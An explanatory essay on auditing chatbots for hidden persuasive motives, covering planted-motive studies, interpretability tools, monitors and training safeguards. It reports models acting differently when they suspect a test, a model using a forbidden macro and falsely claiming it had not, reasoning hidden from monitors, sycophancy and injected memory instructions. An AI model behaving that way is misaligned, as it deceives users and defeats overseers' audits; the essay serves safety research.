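*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this worry. The researchers gave small open models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a fixation on submarines and a preference for Italian food. The last is close to a shop assistant's preference for a brand. They planted each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Tools for reading the models' activations still did far better on some versions than on others. Models were often among the hardest to read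 when the quirk had been mixed into their original training data, as might happen by accident. Models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers were generally harder still.

Planting a motive can also make it artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. One set of published models had learned a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car and answered only "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked a damaged model for an explanation, it gave none, so the interrogation failed because of the damage rather than secrecy. The researchers also examined 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, submarines and food. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the more clearly one tool for reading models' internals showed its quirk (a correlation of 0.76). A correlation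 across only 19 models doesn't prove that the damage hid the quirks, but it means a failed audit of a model with a planted motive is ambiguous too.

Wang and colleagues propose checking that a planted-motive model still talks, reasons and knows facts about as well as the original. One way to repair a model that fails the check is to blend it with the original, number by number:

blended model = (1 − q) × original model + q × planted-motive model

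At q = 1 the model has the full motive and all the damage to its abilities, and at q = 0 it has neither. The researchers look for a value in between that keeps most of the motive and the abilities. They also recommend training on pairs of better and worse replies rather than on examples alone, because it keeps the model closer to the original.

The two objections have opposite implications, and nobody knows which matters more for a commercial chatbot. The results also depend heavily on the choice of training, since AuditBench's investigator did considerably better on models that had learned from documents than on those that had learned from examples. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an audit would find a real hidden motive. AuditBench is more informative about comparisons, such as the advantage of large batches of prompts over a handful of questions.

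Planted motives seem hard to replace, because a test needs a known answer and the natural motives that people know about, such as GPT-4o's flattery, are mostly conspicuous. It is more practical to train motives into models in more natural ways. Szablewski and colleagues have done this, but so far only with models of about a billion parameters.

### When the model suspects an audit

A model with a planted motive at least behaves the same way whether or not it knows about the audit, unless someone trained it otherwise, but current commercial models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in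 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's investigators came closer to measuring changes in behaviour when they examined the activations of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. They judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour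 changed. The audits make the model look safer than it is if it became more careful, but they might make it look worse if it merely played along with an artificial scenario.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, which was given a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

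If those rates held generally, a model's awareness of being tested would greatly affect what an auditor with a limited budget could detect. A model that does not recognise the test and cheats 34% of the time has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of never cheating in 20 runs of a task. The chance rises to 23% for a model that recognises the test and cheats 7% of the time.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals so that they can detect unwritten suspicion that it is being tested and steer its activations during tests. Reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to check for this suspicion. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, according to 凤凰网, while the best earlier model in the test managed only six-minute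 problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to. A future model that mentions tests less often than Mythos 5.2 may therefore be just as suspicious.

Auditors can also make tests look like ordinary use. The conversations that OpenAI replayed, for instance, looked no more like tests to GPT-5.2 than genuine traffic did. This approach suits persuasion better than many other subjects, because an auditor can test for a brand preference by asking which washing machine to buy, as ordinary customers do. To test for sabotage, an auditor has to stage an opportunity for it, and an elaborate one looks artificial.

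Realistic questions help less when a chatbot acts on its motive only with certain users. To find a chatbot that pushes only dependent or desperate people, an auditor has to play such a person convincingly over a long conversation, or use conversations with real users in that state. An auditor who asks a model outright about its hidden goals can hardly disguise the audit.

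## Can a motive be read from inside the model?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called activations, and the model eventually computes the next word from them. If a chatbot recommends the €600 washing machine because raters liked definite purchases, the activations may contain a trace of that reason even when the chatbot denies it. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers have built tools to translate them.

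### Three tools for reading activations

Matching each number to one concept seemed hopeless in early models. One famous unit in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a model has more concepts than numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, simpler network that rebuilds each activation from a long list of learned patterns, called features:

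activation ≈ s₁ × feature₁ + s₂ × feature₂ + s₃ × feature₃ + …

"Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths s are zero, so a few features have to account for each activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, regardless of whether the features make sense to people. A person or an AI model then looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and names it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a name can predict when a feature is active but describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to. For example, a feature named "sales pressure" might actually respond to prices.

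Some researchers doubt that the untangling is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that people can understand most units in current models directly.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes a chatbot's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on conversations where they already know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction told the chatbot to bring up quantum mechanics. The auditor can ask exactly what she wants to know, but her question also suggests a plausible answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording the questions moved its oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles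 also gave confident answers that were made up. One answered a question about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks with a theory about memorable brand names.

The same paper introduces natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, which need no question. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it in four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original:

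score = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

The score measures error by squared distance, where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is a perfect match. Before this training, the researchers taught both copies to work with text summaries written by another Claude model, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The training then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty kept the descriptions close to ordinary English.

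### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They then examined the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

1. The verbaliser described the activation as part of a comic verse, probably about a rabbit.
2. The researchers made a second version of the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
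3. The reconstructor turned both versions back into activations. Subtracting one from the other gave a direction that stands for "mouse instead of rabbit".
4. The researchers added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break and let it continue.

The unaltered model ended the couplet with "starving rabbit", and the altered one with "ferocious mouse". So the description matched something that influenced the rhyme before the model wrote it. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a mouse in the house of a cat.

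The description also contained things not in the prompt, including the heading "Foolish poetry!" and a line about painting in a white jacket.

### The auditing game without the training data

In the original auditing game, the teams that found the model's secret aim could search its training data, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. They built the NLA from the audited model but trained it on general text with none of the invented documents about reward models.

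Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the aim in 12% to 15% of its attempts with the NLA. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed unnecessary chocolate in it and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations behind the reply. Some of the descriptions labelled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

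If the attempts were independent, the auditor would need 14 to 18 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success. But the auditor writes a report after each attempt, whether or not it has found the aim. A developer would therefore have 14 to 18 reports, about two of them correct, and would need some other way to tell which ones.

The researchers also relied on earlier work to choose a layer. They took activations from just before the middle of the model, where that work had found the relevant feature. Text from an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar chatbot would have to try several layers, each with its own NLA.

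The training data was still more useful than the NLA when the auditor knew where to search. When the auditor had only the pretraining texts, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. When it also had the data from later training, it mostly searched that data and did worse, and the NLA helped.

This success, like that of the training data searches, may not carry over to motives that arise by accident. The verbaliser began as a copy of a model trained on descriptions of its own aim, so it already had words to describe that aim.

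### What the tool showed in real Claude models

Anthropic also used NLAs to examine models before releasing them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and before anything in the prompt suggested this. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

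Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to complete a training task without macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned misleading the grader.

NLAs also indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than it said so. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this in 16% of cases, though the model never said it was being tested. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. These percentages are useful mainly for comparing situations. The researchers read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test, so reading more tokens would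 have given higher figures. In one test, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, because few of the 50 tokens fell in the passage where the model expressed it.

The Russian replies are the closest of these cases to manipulation, because the model inferred something about the user from faint cues and acted on it. A chatbot that targets susceptible people has to do something similar. A developer could search the descriptions for signs that the chatbot represents a user as lonely or dependent shortly before it recommends something. This search would miss arbitrary cues, such as the liking for red in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

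### Invented details and cost

The white jacket is a typical error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text the model had been reading, they found many false statements, and further training did not make them less common. Most were still related to the text's subject. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as naming a chronicle that it didn't mention. The descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

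An auditor looking for a hidden motive could therefore put some trust in repeated references to selling, but little in a single mention of a particular brand, even though the brand would identify who benefits.

NLAs also take a lot of computation to train and run. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 300-token shopping reply would take 150,000 tokens. The researchers consider a full reading impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which rules out many of the long conversations in which influence builds up slowly. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

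### Does a good reconstruction make a true explanation?

Anyone can easily catch a description's errors about the text by comparing the two, but false statements about the model's reasons are much harder to catch. Šekrst and Geld argue that the NLA's score can't be used to detect them either, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify an activation, and a description can provide that without explaining the activation.

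One example is a description saying that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt activation. The score measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the explanation is true.

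They compare this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have shown that the model wasn't using the Texas feature to choose its answer. The NLA's score provides no such test.

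Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the text description of the model's activation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and altered the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers much more often after this change, but the result was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards. The altered activation may have worked like a new instruction.

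The researchers also deleted individual claims from descriptions to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the subject did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. The first result looks like evidence that the score favours truth, but Šekrst and Geld think the second is what one would expect if the score measured closeness. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test provides no evidence about statements of purpose.

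Anthropic agrees that the descriptions can be wrong. It reads them for themes and checks a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it. The Russian replies are a good example, because the faulty training data existed regardless of the NLA's description. Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is available mainly for ordinary behaviour. For hidden aims and strategic deception, the only known answers are the ones researchers plant, and a commercial model has no planted answers to check against. Anthropic's advice therefore works best for ordinary behaviour, where the tool is least needed.

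This objection is right about the score, but it is less damaging for a sales motive than for a model's private suspicion that it is being tested. A developer can test a description of the chatbot as steering users toward one brand by changing the brand, its price or its availability and counting the recommendations. The developer still cannot check a claim about why the chatbot does it, such as to please raters or to benefit the manufacturer. Šekrst and Geld propose that every report separate statements about what a chatbot does from statements about why, and mark any claim about purpose as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test.

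### A test on behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps explain behaviour that arose naturally. Three of its four authors had also worked on the NLA paper, so they were not hostile outsiders.

One system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out surprising replies. An AI investigator then edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and counts how often the surprising behaviour still appears. Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, which indicates that the original names were causing it.

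The researchers then showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour substantially. Sometimes this predictor could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied. For Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across all settings, and these differences could be due to chance. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools than the one from Anthropic.

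The tools usually showed both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the NLA output in only 0.6% of cases. Planted motives are easier to detect because they introduce something that doesn't belong, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which the auditor can already see.

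Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the NLA had contributed to Anthropic's own discoveries. They described four of the puzzling behaviours from the NLA paper to older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour, the cause reported in the NLA paper was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In nine attempts out of ten, Opus 4.1's first guess for the replies in Russian was the faulty training data.

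However, a guess doesn't show which hypothesis is correct, and the predictor could only read activations, not alter them as the researchers did with the rabbit. The researchers say the tools may still help scan many transcripts for something odd. But a developer who already suspects a push would do better to edit the prompt and count the results. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2, and the system can be told to look for flattery instead of general surprises.

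### Monitors in production

Anthropic nevertheless runs monitors in production that are based on methods for turning activations into text, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey adds that the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They supplement methods that examine what the model writes, and a chatbot that triggers no alarms may still have a hidden motive.

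Developers use imperfect monitors of a model's internal activity because the alternative, reading its written reasoning, is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says the team has therefore shifted from its long-term attempt to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

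A probe is a monitor that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. This takes almost no computing compared with writing 500 tokens. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models that cheat to earn a high score show a clear internal signal, which probes can detect in real time.

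A probe for manipulation would need labelled examples to learn from. Cheating on a programming task is fairly easy to label, because the task has rules. It is harder to say which recommendations of a €600 washing machine are manipulative. If manipulation is rare, a probe also needs a very low false positive rate, as does a judge that reads replies.

### Has anyone tried this on persuasion?

None of these studies used the tools to find a persuasive aim in a deployed chatbot. The closest evidence comes from studies of planted motives and flattery.

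An activation oracle helped to expose a political slant in AuditBench, opposition to AI regulation, but researchers had planted that slant through narrow extra training.

Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to flattery in a different experiment. They took Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and added a remark such as "I'm pretty sure the poster was in the right" to give the user's opinion. They then asked the model whether its verdict would change without that remark. Models trained on the results of earlier prompt edits became much better at answering. This could help developers find verdicts that depend on what the user wants to hear. The method didn't require reading activations, though, and in a related test a second model trained on the same examples predicted the first one's behaviour just as well. The models had apparently learned how such behaviour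 works from the examples, without special access to their own reasons.

Researchers have also found directions in activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, but the steering experiment by Chang and colleagues showed that these directions do not necessarily measure persuasion. A probe trained on pairs of replies like those of Jiang and colleagues might work better. In each pair, the same model answers the same customer with and without a sales goal, and a developer could train the probe on the difference in activations. If the goal is in the system prompt, however, the probe may detect only that the prompt contains one, which the developer could find out by reading it. To be useful for motives acquired in training, the probe would have to work on models that have the motive but no such instruction.

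Even a perfect translation of a chatbot's activations might not reveal a slight bias. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for detecting the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including reactions that never appear in its output. The paper finds that these concepts are a small part of the model's processing, most of which is automatic. A chatbot that recommends a new machine to 53% of people instead of 50% may have no concept of favouring new machines. In each conversation, its activations might show the same comparison of price, age and repair costs as an unbiased chatbot's.

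## Can design and training keep hidden motives out?

Developers can limit a hidden motive without detecting it. For example, if an assistant saves a memory only after the user confirms it, a web link cannot add a preference for any brand without the user's knowledge. Such measures matter because detection is weakest where hidden attempts to sway users are rare, as Srivastav and colleagues found when they tested AI judges. But each measure blocks only some of the ways a motive can enter.

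### Limiting the weight of approval

In training, a chatbot's score usually combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and users' ratings. A developer can give the ratings so little weight that a flattering reply loses more on the other signals than it gains in approval:

total score = main score + w × approval

Suppose an honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher total only if the weight w on approval is above 0.5, so a weight of 0.45 looks safe. Then another team improves the chatbot's memory, which makes its flattery more personal and raises that reply's approval score to 1.0. The limit drops to 0.4, so the flattering reply now gets the higher total at a weight of 0.45. Neither the weight nor the memory improvement would have caused the problem alone. This resembles OpenAI's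 explanation for the flattering GPT-4o, and OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. Developers should therefore test the combined model as well as each change.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* faults OpenAI for giving too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction. A lower weight would protect most users, but someone who badly wants permission to gamble may approve of encouragement so strongly that even a modest weight would lead the chatbot to give it.

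According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a training signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but if the same grader both trains and measures a model, some of the apparent gain may be flattery that the grader doesn't recognise.

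OpenAI used a similar approach against false claims of success. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that the model could not complete, such as ones that required a disabled browsing tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model's replies were deceptive 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. This training might have helped in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where the failing booking tool posed much the same problem.

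Both successes depended on someone naming the behaviour and building a test for it. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI was still working on reliable measures of emotional dependency, which are hard to build partly because such cases seem to be rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance that the company added later, using cases that its models still handled badly. Detecting a slight preference for new washing machines would need a separate test.

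### Correcting a trait during training

Developers can also act on a trait inside the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which software can extract from a plain description of a trait, such as "sycophantic". It compares the model's activations when the trait is present and when it is absent:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

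The developer can suppress the trait without retraining by subtracting some of this vector while the model writes. The developer can also monitor activations along the vector, for instance to see whether fine-tuning has made the model more sycophantic. This is less certain to work for persuasion, since Chang and colleagues could not reliably make a model more persuasive by adding such vectors.

Inoculation prompting asks the model for the bad behaviour during training. If an instruction already accounts for the behaviour in the training examples, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without that instruction. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which can make a model generally malicious. During training, the system prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Without that prompt, the finished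 model very rarely showed malice.

However, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. If a developer trained a shopping assistant on sales conversations under the instruction "You are a pushy salesman", the assistant could similarly pass every test with a neutral prompt, then become pushy once an operator's system prompt mentioned sales. These experiments didn't show this for sales talk, but a developer using the method should test the model with the kinds of system prompts operators typically write.

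A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remains afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions before training. But in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour at all, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rephrasings, and the best one asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

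Persona vectors and inoculation both start from a description of the unwanted trait. They can therefore suppress sycophancy or salesmanship in unaudited models, but they offer little protection against a motive that nobody has thought of.

### Written rules of character

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how the companies want their models to behave, and both guide training. But writing a rule down does not ensure that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, and the company concluded that it needed strong tests to back up its stated goals.

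Rules against favouring the developer's interests are especially hard to rely on, because the developer may gain when the chatbot breaks them. When xAI told Grok 4 to disregard Elon Musk's views, it was addressing a bias that users had already noticed. A chatbot that slightly favoured its developer's products would break the same kind of rule, but users would be less likely to notice.

The rules are still useful to investigators, because they help to distinguish an unintended push, such as Grok's praise for Hitler, from company policy.

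### Who may instruct the chatbot

A system prompt is short enough for a second employee to read every change before it takes effect. But reviewing only the edits can miss old instructions that a software update restores, as happened with Grok in July 2025. The review therefore has to cover the complete text that the model receives.

Developers can also decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI trains its models to follow OpenAI's instructions over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's. An OpenAI rule against exploiting customers' worries would override an operator's order to exploit them. But the same ranking puts the operator's sales goal above a customer's request for neutral advice. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether users can extract a secret from the system prompt. A model that passes will keep a shop's supplier prices secret, and probably the shop's hidden sales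 goal too.

A stricter measure is to forbid some goals altogether. Srivastav and colleagues cite reports of mental health apps prompted to promote drug sales without disclosing the advertising. A developer can prohibit this in its terms and train the model to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini pursued an overt sales goal in 66.9% of replies, while its GPT-6.1-sol almost never did, which Jiang and colleagues take as evidence that such safeguards are possible.

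A model that rejects every goal that conflicts with its own advice subjects every business that uses it to the preferences it acquired in training. For example, if training had biased it toward recommending new washing machines over repairs, even an honest repair shop could not correct the bias with an instruction.

The model also can't determine from the prompt's description whether an operator's goal is legitimate. When the prompt described the goal as company policy approved by management and the legal team, the Gemini models repeated this claim to customers in 11% to 29% of replies. In one case in the study, a chatbot used the supposed policy to talk a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery.

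Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals. An appliance shop, for instance, would declare that its assistant promotes a certain brand. An auditor who found the assistant pushing that brand could then look up the goal instead of inferring it from the wording. Such inference is little better than guessing when the operator hides the goal well.

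The register would show which assistants had a goal, but not whether the goal caused a particular reply, since models also push options without one. At the rates the study found for open models with an overt goal, about a quarter of the pushes by assistants with a registered goal would probably have happened even without the goal. A push that matched no registered goal would point to an undeclared instruction, planted text or the model's training.

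Dishonest operators could leave goals out of the register. A developer that hosts the model could check system prompts against the register. It would need to automate the checks, since outside companies' chatbot plugins run on more than 10,000 websites. It could not check an operator that runs an open model on its own computers.

### Keeping web pages and memories from giving orders

OpenAI trains its models to ignore instructions in web pages, emails and other outside content. In case that training fails, GPT-5 can open only saved copies of web pages once it has used a connection to a private source, such as the user's email. Hidden instructions then can't make it send private data to a live website. But a saved page can still promote a brand and influence what the user chooses.

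The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found are a harder case. The request to remember a company reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a model that ranks users above web pages would still obey. A developer could prevent this by making the assistant show each proposed memory and ask before saving it. The assistant could also record where each memory came from and treat memories as information about the user, never as standing instructions.

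Memories that users can see and edit help the people who look at them. But many participants in the advertising experiments overlooked or misread a "Sponsored" label, and many users would probably approve a memory that calls a company a trusted source.

A web page can also influence a chatbot without giving it instructions. A manufacturer's website may list a new machine's true advantages and omit its drawbacks, but a chatbot that refused to read such pages would give worse advice. Isolation can stop outsiders from giving the chatbot orders, but they can still supply one-sided evidence.

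### Separating advertisements from answers

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and Anthropic announced that Claude would have none (*Claude is a space to think*).

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | Labelled and separate from the answer, for adults on the Free and Go plans | None |
| Paid influence on answers | Ruled out | Ruled out, including product placements the user did not ask for |
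| Basis for choosing advertisements | Topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to advertisements | Not applicable |
| Topics without advertisements nearby | Sensitive or regulated ones, such as health and politics | All |
| Possible changes | More formats and ways to buy advertising | Anthropic would explain its reasons if it revisited the policy |

OpenAI's separation of advertising from answers stops advertisers from directly influencing what the chatbot says, provided that the company also keeps advertising revenue out of the chatbot's training. Users can delete their advertising data, stop the system from using past chats and memories to choose advertisements, or accept fewer free messages to avoid advertisements.

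Anthropic objects that even separate advertisements reward a company for keeping people in the chat. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. The most helpful conversation might be a short one about stress or habits, but a longer one offers more chances to sell something. Anthropic also expects companies to blur the boundary as they come to depend on the revenue.

This is a reasonable worry, though it partly applies to Anthropic's business too. A company that sells subscriptions also wants people to keep coming back, but it has less reason to care which washing machine they buy.

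OpenAI reported in March that its advertisements had not affected measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Neither result shows that the answers are independent, because people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues found replies with hidden advertisements more credible than those without. A better check would compare how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising. Subscribers to the more expensive plans, who see no advertisements, could be a comparison group.

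Both statements concern the companies' own chatbots. They would not stop the household-advice site from using the same models to sell appliances.

### Releasing slowly and withdrawing quickly

If other measures fail, a staged release can limit how many people a hidden motive affects. Suppose 500,000 users a week ask a chatbot whether to repair or replace an appliance, and a new version recommends replacement three percentage points more often. In the first week, about 15,000 more people would receive that advice if the new version went to everyone, compared with about 150 if it went to a random 1%. The 5,000 conversations in that smaller group would also give a good chance of detecting the difference from the old version, but only if someone counts the recommendations.

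Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when users like the new version. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* goes further and proposes giving expert testers a collective veto. If they felt that something was off, the company would have to convince them before it could release the model. A veto could keep out a motive that nobody has identified, though it would also cause some false alarms. OpenAI also plans to let volunteers try some models earlier, but volunteers may not include the users who are most easily swayed.

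Withdrawing a model doesn't fix a problem that its replacement shares, and the earlier GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI says system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. They are therefore better for emergency repairs than for lasting ones.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

A more radical proposal is never to reward a model for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The non-profit LawZero is developing the system, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads its research. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to build intelligence while limiting two other ingredients of agency, the pursuit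 of goals and the means to act.

The design has four main steps:

1. Software rewrites most of the training text as records of who claimed what. It reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, the results of computations and proofs.
2. The predictor learns to explain these records. "The machine saves water" is one possible explanation for a manufacturer's claim that it does, and the wish to sell machines is another.
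3. Training judges the predictor only on a fixed set of data. Purchases, ratings and return visits after release play no part, even in choosing between versions.
4. Before releasing an answer, separate code asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the code withholds the answer.

Such a predictor could forecast that a certain reply would lead a woman to buy the €600 machine, but training would never have rewarded it for making that happen. It could still become dangerous by accident, so Bengio and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of this:

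probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that would be dangerous among randomly initialised, untrained predictors with a similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, severely harming 100 users of a mental health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

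The researchers acknowledge that this number illustrates the idea and does not estimate a real risk. One shared misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. The formula does not assume independence, but nobody can directly calculate C or R. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

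The argument is also weaker for the washing-machine tilt than for a long campaign of deception. It covers harms that need many coordinated mistakes or very large ones, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by poor data. A tilt from sales-heavy web pages is a small mistake that needs no coordination. Recording the pages as sellers' claims should reduce the tilt, but the software to do this doesn't exist yet, and the paper specifies only what that software must achieve.

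An honest prediction can also change what it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a washing machine will sell out, people may rush to buy it and make the forecast true. A forecast of plentiful stock might have been just as accurate, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between the two. Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to the surrounding code, under explicit rules that people can audit.

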